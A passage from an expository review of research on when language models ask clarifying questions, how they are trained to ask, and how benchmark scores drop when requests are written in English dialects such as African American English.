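Su and Cardie then supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, much as a chatbot does when it searches the web. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but no model asked about them more often, and most asked less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked about 0.3% of them, down from 2.3%. GPT-4o also became less likely to call them ambiguous (62.4%, down from 80.3%). The models seem to have treated the questions as clear because the passages made an answer easier to find, even though the passages couldn't show which "Annie"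 the user meant.

All ten models are now old, but newer ones behave similarly on the same collection. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, and GLM-5, a Chinese model, on 0.9%.

### After the first question

A model that asks must then decide what to do with the reply. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,020 ambiguous requests, most of them written by language models. Each request continues in six ways, one for each type of user reply to a clarifying question. If the request is for a three-day trip, the "precise" user replies with a city, dates, a budget and a wish to see temples. The "partial-vague" user says "Somewhere in Japan in early spring." The "refusal" user says "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine." The other three respectively contradict themselves, get facts wrong and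 change the subject.

The prompt instructed models to choose between answering and asking, and to begin by stating their choice. The results therefore don't show how often models ask without that instruction. With it, the ten models asked clarifying questions in response to 53% to 89% of the opening requests. All of those requests were ambiguous, so the test cannot distinguish a model that notices ambiguity from one that asks about everything.

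Luo and colleagues count it as correct to answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and to ask again after the other four types of reply. They report "a consistent under-clarification bias", meaning that models answer too soon. That fits Qwen-2.5-7B, which asked again after only 36.5% of the vague replies, but other models asked too often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered after only 36.8% of the precise replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash after only 14.5% of the refusals. Seven of the ten models responded to a refusal with another question more than half the time. Some of those questions may have been reasonable, since the study set the "correct" choice by type of user and did not check what each conversation still lacked. Still, it is hard to defend asking another question when the user has just said that anything is fine.

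They also report that accuracy falls sharply as conversations get longer, but part of this fall appears to come from their scoring method. For nearly every model, the second-turn score is almost exactly the first-turn accuracy multiplied by the second-turn accuracy they report elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 75.1% of first decisions correctly and 74.8% of second ones, which multiply to 56.2%, and its second-turn score is 56.3%. A second decision seems to have earned credit only when the first was also correct. In that case, scores would fall even if a model decided equally well at every turn.

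### Is that too few questions?

Judging whether models ask too little requires a standard for when a question is warranted. Zhang and colleagues rely on two graduate students, who judged whether 100 of the vague requests called for a clarifying question. The students thought at least 96% of the intent-vague requests and all of the fully vague ones did, which makes the models' ask rates look very low.

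However, the students saw the complete request next to the vague one. Someone who has just read that the user wants a private room will notice that "Palo Alto Japanese food" doesn't mention it. Zhang and colleagues attribute users' vague requests to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining not knowing what one knows, and their student annotators were exposed to the same problem. The students also didn't have to ask anyone a question or wait for a reply. Showing them only the vague request and letting them choose between answering and asking would have been more informative.

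The quality of the answers better shows how much harm guessing does. VagueBench scores each final answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the intents and details of the complete request, with deductions for unsupported additions. With its ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete requests, 0.49 on intent-vague ones and 0.38 on fully vague ones. Removing the intent did fairly little harm, presumably because it can be guessed from the details. Most readers would guess that someone who wants five bullet points about an article's economic implications wants a summary. By the rule that a question should save more trouble than it causes, many of the intent-vague requests may not have warranted one. The case that models should ask more is much stronger for fully vague requests, where the loss is about twice as large.

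In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 typed conversations between people doing a building task in the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see a target structure but can't touch the blocks, and tells the other, the builder, where to place them. Experts had already marked where a phrase such as "that" or "the red end" could refer to more than one thing.

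The conversations contain 182 clarification questions, but the players hardly ever asked about ambiguous references and guessed at the meaning instead. Of 40 such references, only one came close to being the subject of a later clarification question. Many of the 40 were harmless, as when an architect said "that's perfect" without specifying what was perfect. Builders did ask when an instruction left out something they needed ("what color blocks?").

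The human builders also resolved doubts by building something and then asking "like that?" There were 218 of these confirmation questions, more than the number of clarification questions. When one architect asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one", the builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work. A language model given the same instruction asked which block the architect meant. At 16 places where a phrase could refer to more than one object, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question five times and the human builders never did. These numbers are tiny, and the models were instructed to include a question whenever something might be unclear.

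So a low ask rate does not by itself indicate poor communication. People in this task asked less than the experiments with imagined bars and kitchen cabinets would suggest. But guessing worked for the builders because the architect could immediately see every block and object. A chatbot's user can check a guess this way only if the answer shows what the model assumed. The closest thing to "like that?" in a chat is an answer followed by a check on whether it fits, which VagueBench counts as not asking.

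### What developers say they want

OpenAI introduced the current version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In the accompanying post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models should go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions, while remaining faithful to them. A new subsection on context explains how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). These changes emphasize better guessing, though evidence about what a user wants can also show that a guess is unsafe.

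The previous version of the Model Spec was more explicit about asking, at least for models that take actions. OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, "and ask clarifying questions as appropriate". When OpenAI introduced an earlier version in February 2025, it said that models should "clarify assumptions and uncertain details" when appropriate. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so a reversal on asking seems unlikely.

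Anthropic relies more on the model's discretion. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct any rules itself. In its summary of the document, Anthropic says Claude should treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". This fits a charitable reading of users' requests. It could support asking a question, so that the user decides, or answering directly on the assumption that they meant what they wrote.

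Neither company's statements imply how often a model should ask. A model that asks about 2% of vague requests could be asking "as appropriate" if it guesses well and makes its assumptions visible. The results for fully vague requests suggest that models often don't guess well enough. The benchmarks don't show whether models state their assumptions, because none of them scores this separately. The tests also give models no memories of the user, which an assistant may have in everyday use.

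### Whose English the tests use

None of these benchmarks varies the user's variety of English. The six kinds of user in ClarifyMT-Bench differ in how cooperative and accurate they are, but not in dialect or first language. Luo and colleagues had annotators remove ungrammatical requests, which could also have removed requests written in dialect or learner English. The Minecraft players write informally ("diagonally or nah?"), but Madge and colleagues don't compare groups of speakers.

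VagueBench starts with requests from real users, all in English and from a single platform. Some of these users may well write nonstandard English, but a language model rewrites both vague versions to make them fluent, which probably removes much of it. In the tenant's message about the landlord, this rewriting could easily change "be shutting off" to "is shutting off" before any model could misread the original or ask what it meant.

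## How are models trained to ask?

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) asked several chat models, "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback. Neither asked which sport the user meant. "Football" means soccer in Britain and American football in the United States, so each model in effect guessed which English the user spoke.

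Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that preference tuning encourages this. Raters usually compare replies without seeing how the conversation would continue. A clarifying question looks like a delay because its benefit appears only after the user has replied. Raters may therefore prefer a direct answer, which looks finished even if it assumes something the user never said. The researchers offer this as speculation and didn't test whether raters do prefer answers.

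*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) gives some indirect support. It reports an experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning that learns directly from pairs of replies. The longer a small model, Mistral 7B, trained this way, the less its clarifying questions matched the points where people would ask them (correlation −0.78). The paper also reports that the assistant asked a question of any kind in only 11.83% of the examples in UltraChat, a fine-tuning dataset, and 18.35% of those in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. A simpler cause, alongside the raters' preferences, may be that the training data contains few questions for models to imitate.

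### Rating a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi judge a clarifying question by how well the model answers after the user replies to it, and call the resulting labels "double-turn" preferences.

One query in their data is "where were the olympic games held in greece". The answer is Olympia for the ancient games and Athens for the modern ones, so the method imagines two users, each of whom wants one of those answers. The model drafts six clarifying questions, such as whether the user means the ancient or the modern games. A simulated user replies to each question on behalf of each imagined user, and the model then answers. With k imagined users, a question's score is the share who end up with the answer they wanted:

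score = (1/k) × (number of users who get their expected answer)

Answering "Athens" straight away satisfies one of the two users and scores 0.5. Asking the question scores 1 if the model then gives both users the right city. If the model gets one of them wrong even after the reply, asking also scores 0.5, and the direct answer ranks higher because ties go to answering. The method therefore ranks a question first only when the model can use the reply. It turns these rankings into pairs and trains the model on them with DPO.

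Apart from the tie-break, asking a question carries no penalty here. A question beats an answer if it helps even one more imagined user, and a rare reading counts as much as a common one. That could benefit speakers of a less common variety, but only if the list of possible answers includes their reading. The lists come from human annotators or from the guesses of an older model, Llama 2.

The table gives results on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, the same collection of factual questions that Su and Cardie used. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of expected answers that the model gave with the share of its answers that were expected. The models in the last three rows always ask a question.

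| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitates example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then learns from an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then learns from double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn preferences beat the ordinary reward model, which was trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn ratings, by four to six points. In this comparison, both methods only ranked questions against other questions. The result is good evidence that single-turn ratings are poor at identifying useful questions, but it doesn't show that they favour answers over questions, as originally suspected.

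Asking also helped with questions that had only one answer, raising Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this to mean that clarifying questions can help a model recall facts. Some of the gain may have come from hints, because the simulated user was given the intended answer. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have hinted at it.

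They also trained versions that could choose between asking and answering. These asked for clarification on about 56% to 61% of the questions, and their choices were not much better than chance. The Llama 2 version's decisions matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for a model that asked equally often but at random. Its F1 was 24.3, against 23.4 for the random model. It was somewhat better at recognizing clear questions that it could already answer correctly (61.9% against 55.4%). The training seems to have improved the clarifying questions much more than the decisions about when to ask them.

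The queries are real Google searches in English, so they may include several varieties of the language. But GPT-4 wrote the example clarifying questions and replies, so the models learned to interpret replies in GPT-4's English. GPT-4 also played the user in the tests.

### Estimating doubt from imagined replies

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) introduces INTENT-SIM, a method for deciding when to ask. It adds a check before the model answers, without retraining the model. A model's answers can vary because the request is ambiguous or because the model doesn't know the facts, and asking the user helps only with ambiguity. INTENT-SIM tries to isolate ambiguity by looking at the range of things the user might mean.

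The model first writes a clarifying question, then writes ten replies as if it were the user. A second program groups the replies that mean the same thing. Doubt about what the user means is estimated by the entropy of these groups, the same measure that Taparia and colleagues applied to groups of answers. In one example, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, and it asks what type of trunk the user means. Of the simulated replies, 60% describe the luggage space of a car and 40% a large box, which gives an entropy of 0.67. When a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the replies mean awards won and 20% mean nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.50. The model therefore has more reason to ask a question about the translation.

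The results are modest. Zhang and Choi tested six combinations of task and model, using GPT-3 and two versions of LLaMA-2. In four of the six, INTENT-SIM was the best of four methods at identifying which requests a question would help. Its highest score was 0.628, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-3 could ask about only 30% of the factual questions, INTENT-SIM's choices achieved 49% of the improvement from asking about all of them. A simpler method, measuring how much the model's answers varied, did equally well in that test. With the smaller LLaMA-2, INTENT-SIM achieved only 26% of the possible improvement, slightly worse than choosing at random.

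Because the same model plays the assistant and the user, INTENT-SIM shares any blind spot the model has about a variety of English. The trunk example is a mild case, since the luggage space of a car is a "boot" in Britain and a British writer is unlikely to have meant the reading that got 60% of the replies. In a more serious case, the model would miss a reading altogether, as could happen with REVOIR and the closed account. The entropy would then be zero and the model wouldn't ask. The tests used Google searches, handwritten sentences for translation and pairs of ambiguous sentences, but they couldn't have revealed this problem because they didn't compare varieties of English.

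### Mapping out possible conversations

When a model can ask several questions in a conversation, a single reward at the end doesn't show which questions helped. Zhang, Bao and colleagues, who built VagueBench, designed DialogGRPO to solve this problem. Its name comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that has a model produce several outputs for the same input and compares each output's score with the group's average.

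DialogGRPO starts by building a map of possible conversations for each of 4,680 training requests. Each point on the map is a state, defined by the intents and details the assistant has gathered so far, and questions connect the states.

For "Palo Alto Japanese food", the first state contains only the city and the cuisine. A stronger model, GLM-5.1, is given the complete request and drafts several questions that might reveal the missing details. The simulated user, also GLM-5.1, replies to each one. "Which area would you like to dine in?" reveals the area and leads to a new state. A question about allergies reveals nothing, but the method keeps it as an example of a wasted turn.

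Asking about the area and then the budget yields the same information as asking in the opposite order, so the method merges the two resulting states, which makes the map a graph rather than a tree. A path ends when the assistant has all the information, when a language model rates the information as sufficient for a good answer, or when the path reaches a maximum length.

Each complete path earns a reward:

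R(path) = F1 − λL

F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how well the answer at the end of the path covers the complete request. L is the number of questions and λ is the penalty for each. Individual questions earn two rewards. The immediate reward depends on n, the number of missing items that the question reveals:

immediate = α × min(n, n_max)

The constant α sets the size of this reward, and n_max caps it so that one very productive question doesn't dominate. The lookahead reward is the average reward of K paths that the method samples from the state the question leads to:

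lookahead = (1/K) × Σ R(path)

A question's total reward is the sum of the two. If it reveals nothing, it gets the average lookahead reward at that state minus λ. The method then compares each question with the others at the same state:

A = (total − group mean) / group standard deviation

The next table is a worked example with three questions for the restaurant request. The lookahead values and the settings α = 0.1, n_max = 2 and λ = 0.05 are invented.

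| Question | Items revealed | Immediate | Lookahead | Total | A | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What's the occasion, and what's your budget? | 2 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 3.53 |
| Which area would you like to dine in? | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.07 | 0.93 |
| Do you have any allergies? | 0 | 0 | none | 0.775 | −1.19 | 0.31 |

The third question's total is the average of the two lookahead values, 0.825, minus the penalty of 0.05. The last column is exp(A/β), with β set to 1. Training then maximizes the average of

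exp(A/β) × log π(question | conversation so far)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the question. In other words, the model imitates all three questions, but it imitates the first over ten times as strongly as the third. A smaller β would widen the gap.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues call the method offline because all the simulated conversations take place before training begins. This avoids running a simulated user at every training step, but the model can learn only from those conversations. The model is not given the missing information. It learns to ask the questions that GLM-5.1 wrote with access to that information, so it probably also learns what users of this one platform tend to leave out.

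### What DialogGRPO changed

The next table compares versions of one model, Qwen3.5-27B. The first three columns give ask rates, and the last two give VagueBench's score for the final answer. "Uncertainty of Thoughts" is an earlier method that calculates during the conversation which questions to ask.

| Version | Asks: intent-vague | Asks: fully vague | Asks: complete | Answer: fully vague | Answer: complete |
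|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best paths | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

After training, the model asked about nearly all the vague requests and very few of the complete ones, whereas prompting alone increased questions about both almost equally. The method also worked on smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct asked about around 1% of vague requests before training, and 76.6% of intent-vague and 82.0% of fully vague ones afterward.

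Most of the improvement in ask rates came from the conversations themselves. Supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates the highest-scoring paths, already reached 82.0% and 85.6%. The model's restraint on complete requests is more likely to come from training on paths that end once the assistant knows enough than from the comparison between questions. Both the fine-tuned version and the one trained with the comparison learned from such paths, and the fine-tuned version was almost as restrained. Zhang, Bao and colleagues credit the comparison, saying that it discourages asking when every available question would reveal little. The formula doesn't seem to have that effect, because if all the questions at a state earn the same reward, A is 0 and every question gets a weight of 1, which is ordinary imitation.

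The answer score for complete requests rose by 0.16, from 0.58 to 0.74, although the model hardly asked any questions about them, so training must have improved the answers in some other way, perhaps by discouraging additions that the user didn't request. The score for fully vague requests rose by 0.29. That is 0.13 more than for complete requests, and roughly that much of the rise may come from what the model learned by asking questions. The score for intent-vague requests rose by 0.15, from 0.49 to 0.64, which is no more than for complete requests. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can often guess a missing intent from the details.

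Removing the lookahead reward lowered the answer scores by 0.06 to 0.07, while removing the immediate reward mainly reduced how much each question revealed. Even the full version recovered only 0.87 missing items per question on fully vague requests. At that rate, it would take five or six questions to recover everything missing from an average request of this kind.

In one conversation with the trained model, a user asks about short-term stocks for the following Monday. The model asks whether they want recommendations or technical analysis, then how much risk they will accept, then whether they are an individual investor. It finally suggests looking at leading companies in popular sectors and says compliance rules prevent it from naming specific stocks. The third question may not have been worth asking, since the advice would suit most individual investors, and no answer would have led the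 model to name the stocks the user seems to have wanted. The reward measures how much of the complete request the answer covers, not how much the user gains from each detail.

The skill transferred less well to AmbigQA. After training, Qwen3.5-27B asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions and Gemma3-27B on 34.4%, up from 1.1% each. The published scores imply that about two-thirds of their clarifying questions were about ambiguous items, but well over half of AmbigQA's items are ambiguous, so asking at random would have produced nearly the same share. Training on VagueBench teaches a model to detect missing information, whereas AmbigQA requires it to detect a second meaning in the wording. Dialect wording often creates this second kind of ambiguity.

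The training and test requests all come from one platform and are in English, and GLM-5.1 writes the user's replies. The training therefore includes replies like "around $120 per person", but few or none in African American English or learner English.

### Questions that change the outcome

A model can ask often without asking useful questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies "strategic clarification", which means asking only when the reply will narrow down what the user could mean. It uses shopping conversations in which a customer refers to an item, such as "that jacket", and the assistant has a list of possible items. The assistant can ask up to three questions about properties such as brand, price or position in the shop. It gains 1 point for a correct choice, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question.

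With two equally likely jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one question that separates them scores 0.9. If only one jacket is on the list, any question just lowers the score. The best number of questions therefore depends on the conversation. The researchers calculated it with a program that is given the right item and always asks about the property that best divides the remaining items. Of the 2,483 test conversations, 1,701 needed no question.

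Without training to ask, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked a question in 51.9% of the conversations that didn't need one and asked none in 73.9% of those that did. These figures partly reflect a broad definition of a question. Most of the model's questions were offers of help, such as whether the customer wanted to add the jeans to a cart, and 87.5% of them ruled out no items, so they didn't help clarify what the customer meant.

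The researchers then compared four kinds of training. The percentages below show how often each model asked the right number of questions and then chose the right item.

| Training | Conversations needing two questions | Needing three or more | Average points, all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.486 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.9% | 47.9% | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 66.0% | 25.0% | 0.926 |
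| ArCHer | 62.3% | 20.0% | 0.918 |
| BACE | 85.3% | 56.2% | 0.940 |

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the program's choices. The other three methods started from the fine-tuned model and trained it further on the points it earned. GRPO and ArCHer made it worse on the harder conversations. The version of GRPO used here gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, so it reinforces useful and redundant questions equally. In one of the five GRPO training runs, the model almost stopped asking second questions, which partly explains GRPO's low average. ArCHer estimates the value of each turn separately, but the model it trained still tended to stop one question too early.

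The typical mistake is stopping before only one item is left. In one example, a request about a gray jacket could have meant any of eight items. The fine-tuned model asked about the brand, which left five, then about left or right, which left two, and then about top or bottom, which left one. The models trained with GRPO and ArCHer stopped after two questions and chose the wrong one of the remaining two.

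Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and trains a small added component to decide whether to ask or answer. That component keeps track of which items are still possible, and in practice it learned to ask while more than one remained. BACE did better than fine-tuning alone on the longest conversations but was only 0.002 points ahead overall.

After fine-tuning on only 150 conversations, the model could almost perfectly separate requests that needed a question from those that didn't. However, the list of items makes that decision easy, because it contains only one item when the request is unambiguous. In ordinary chat, the model has to generate the possible meanings itself, and an unfamiliar variety of English causes trouble at this step. The training conversations come from an English shopping dataset, and the customer's replies are fixed phrases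 like "It's M", which are always correct and don't belong to any particular variety.

### Disagreement between models

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) creates training examples without human labels. Five different language models answer the same request, and the method groups their answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If even one answer differs in meaning from the rest, the entropy rises to 0.50, above the 0.45 threshold for treating the request as unclear. Another model judges from the request itself whether something important is missing. When the two tests disagree, as they did for 52% of the training examples, a further model decides.

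For each unclear request, the method drafts three clarifying questions, simulates a reply to each, and has the five models answer again. It keeps the question that most reduces the entropy. Yang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 of these examples, using supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

On CLAMBER, a test in which half the requests need clarification, the model correctly decided whether to ask 65.2% of the time, up from 54.9% before training. On another test, IN3, its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 87.0%, but about 88% of the requests in IN3 need clarification, so a model that always asked would have done slightly better. The entropy calculation improved the choice of questions. On a third test, the model trained with it asked about the right kind of missing information 55.2% of the time, compared with 43.1% for a version with supervised fine-tuning alone.

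DeepSeek-V3 writes both the clarifying questions and the simulated replies, and Yang and colleagues don't say where their training requests came from. If all five models misread a dialect sentence in the same way, the method may label the sentence as clear because they agree, and teach the new model to guess. If only some of them misread it, the method may teach the new model to question a sentence that its writer would consider clear.

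### Training with simulated users

Even a relevant question looks useless in training if the simulated user gives the wrong reply. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes another training method, which rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps the model answer. Training with a simulated user of 7 billion parameters gave results close to those with GPT-4o, but training with one of 3 billion produced a model that asked about fewer ambiguous requests and gave worse answers. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the 7-billion-parameter simulator's replies fitted the user's intent every time, while the 3-billion-parameter simulator's did so once.

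Simulated users' replies can also fit the intent but differ from what real users write. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks for an online shop. The simulated users were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. The study tested agents rather than training them to ask questions, but it gives reason to doubt that success with simulated users will carry over equally to everyone.

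## Do models misread English dialects more often?

In nearly every published comparison, language models do worse on dialect than on Standard English. Their scores fall by anywhere from about 2 percentage points to more than 14, depending partly on who or what wrote the dialect version. But most of these tests score only the final answer, and a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model misunderstood the request.

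### A guessing game with a known answer

*MD3* (Eisenstein, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) is the dataset that comes closest to testing intent, because it records what each speaker was trying to get across. Pairs of people in the United States, India and Nigeria played a game like Taboo over online calls. One player had to get the other to say a target, such as "science fiction", without using it or any of five forbidden words.

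In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) gave models transcripts of these games, cut off just before the correct guess, and asked them to guess the target. They used only games the human players had solved. A model succeeded if it produced the target and none of the forbidden words.

Ryan and colleagues compared small models, with 7 billion parameters, before and after "alignment", which here means supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning. Accuracy differed between varieties of English by about 1 point before alignment and by as much as 17.1 points afterwards. For example, fine-tuning Mistral 7B into the chat model OpenChat raised accuracy by 36.3 points on American dialogues, 27.9 on Nigerian ones and 20.3 on Indian ones.

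Alignment may not have created the gap, because low scores before alignment could have hidden one that was already there. At that stage, Llama 2 found the target only about 5% of the time and Mistral about 8%, whatever the variety. A model that has not been aligned may not attempt the task at all. If it plays the game properly only one time in ten, a real difference of 16 points between varieties will appear as 1.6 points.

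The dialogues also aren't matched across countries. Players in all three countries drew from the same pool of targets, but each pair of players made up its own clues. In one Nigerian game, the describer asks about the three types of class in senior secondary school, and the guesser lists "Commercial, Science, Art". The describer picks "the middle one", gets the guesser to say "fiction" by asking about films that aren't real, and says to join the two. A model could fail here because it loses track of the roundabout exchange, even if it understands Nigerian English well.

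The game was also harder for some players. American pairs reported solving 83.7% of their word prompts, Indian pairs 77.5% and Nigerian pairs 67.8%. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the targets probably still favour Western people and things. Difficulty alone doesn't neatly explain the models' results, because OpenChat gained more on the Nigerian dialogues than on the Indian ones. But the Nigerian players also skipped 23.7% of word prompts, about twice the rate of the other groups, which may have left them with easier prompts.

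Later work with the same recordings found a similar order. Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2024), in *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, hid the target word in American and Indian dialogues and had models either predict it or choose it from a set. Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein (2025) gave Mistral and Gemma an add-on called LoRDD, designed to help with dialect. Even with the add-on, a 25% accuracy gap remained between Indian and American English, compared with 4.5% between Nigerian and American English.

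### The same question in two varieties

Matched pairs avoid differences in content, but a person or a program has to write the dialect version. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) converted three sets of multiple-choice questions into six dialects with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammar rules documented by linguists. It can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". They left the answer options in Standard English.

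Their main results cover only the questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard English. Accuracy on those questions in AAE and Singapore English fell by 5.0 to 16.7 points for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google users, and by 7.7 to 21.6 points for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

These figures overstate the difference. Any change of wording will turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, especially when a model is partly guessing, and these figures include only the first kind of change. Gemma 2B, the smallest of the three models, is an extreme case. It lost 21.6% of its right answers on MMLU when the questions changed from Standard English to Singapore English, but it scored 34.1% in both, so it must have gained about as many new ones. If Pan and colleagues had started from the questions it answered correctly in Singapore English, switching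 to Standard English would have looked about equally harmful.

Over all the questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 1.9 points on BoolQ and 2.3 on MMLU in AAE, and by 3.1 and 2.8 points in Singapore English. Similar losses appear in most of the comparisons, and each comparison covers thousands of questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The overall figures for Chicano English are harder to interpret because the program changed only about 6,800 of the 11,700 MMLU questions, while the Standard English score covers all of them.

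Much of the loss in accuracy came from three rules: using "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a problem with the heat"), dropping "is" or "are" before a noun phrase, and replacing "you" with "y'all". On the questions where a rule applied and which the model had first answered correctly, each rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss. Since "y'all" barely changes a question's meaning, the models may have had trouble with unexpected wording in general, without settling on a wrong meaning.

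In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the AAE versions, following instructions based on 11 grammatical features. They tested seven models on 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic problems and found much larger losses on MMLU. The models also explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in AAE, which may reflect how they treat the writer more than what they understood.

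For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 programming, maths, logic and planning problems in AAE. The writers checked each other's work for naturalness. People who didn't speak AAE then checked that the rewrites kept the essential information, with GPT-4o as a further check.

The table compares results for AAE from the three studies, using overall accuracy.

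| Who or what wrote the AAE | Test | Model | Standard English | AAE | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar rules | BoolQ | GPT-4o-mini | 87.7% | 85.8% | 1.9 |
| Grammar rules | MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 71.5% | 69.2% | 2.3 |
| Language model | MMLU, science and maths | GPT-4 Turbo | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 |
| Language model | MMLU, social science | GPT-4 Turbo | 85.3% | 71.1% | 14.2 |
| Language model | Logic problems | GPT-4 Turbo | 63.8% | 62.0% | 1.8 |
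| AAE speakers | Mixed reasoning | o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| AAE speakers | Mixed reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| AAE speakers | Mixed reasoning | GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |

The rows use different models, but two of the studies tested Mistral 7B on MMLU questions. Its score fell by 1.8 points when grammar rules produced the AAE and by 3.8 to 6.4 points, depending on the subject, when a language model did. Part of that difference may come from changes to the questions' meaning. When Zhou and colleagues converted the AAE versions back into Standard English, 93.7% kept the original meaning. If the other 6.3% lost or changed something needed to answer correctly, they could account for much of the smaller losses, though probably not for the whole 14-point loss in social science.

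About four-fifths of GPT-4o's 11.6-point loss comes from 240 planning problems, which involve working out how long a multi-step task will take. Its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2% on these problems and by about 3 points on everything else. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, it solved 66.2% of the AAE planning problems, so it could evidently understand many of the problems it had got wrong when answering directly.

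### Why dialect written by people lowers scores more

Lin and colleagues tested whether models did worse on the AAE problems simply because the wording was less predictable. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the words of a text lower probability. For Llama 3.1 70B, average perplexity was 9.4 on the Standard English problems and 17.5 on the AAE ones. They then added typing errors to the Standard English problems until their perplexity was at least as high as that of the AAE problems. The larger models still did better on the misspelled problems, so perplexity alone doesn't explain the lower scores on AAE.

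Next, they used rules like those in Multi-VALUE to add AAE grammar to the Standard English problems. Accuracy generally fell as they added more features, but even the versions with the most features lowered accuracy less than the ones people had written.

The difference seems to lie partly in phrasing that the rules don't cover. The apostrophe, "gon", "gotta" and "up" were among the words and marks that best distinguished the human-written AAE. "Up" has no special grammar in AAE, but the writers used it in phrases such as "wrap it up", where the original problem said "encode the answer". GPT-4o tended to do worse on problems with more of these words (correlation −0.32). The link with a list of 12 well-known AAE features was slightly weaker (−0.26). Neither correlation is strong, so most of the variation between problems remains unexplained.

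Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to the "conversational norms" of AAE. That may be right, but "wrap it up" is also informal and much less specific than "encode the answer". A Standard English speaker rewriting the problem for a friend might lose the same detail. Testing this would require casual rewrites in both varieties, but the study compares casual AAE with formal Standard English. The tweet pairs that Harvey and colleagues criticized have the same weakness.

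Some of the errors look like misread intent. One programming problem said "you gon' write a python function, python_function", which tells the model what to name the function. GPT-4o took it as a general statement and didn't use the name. Lin and colleagues also list "He don't take no breaks" and "half as much as he be runnin'" among the wordings that can mislead models, but another example on their list, "4 fewer boxes of apple pie than on Sunday", isn't dialect.

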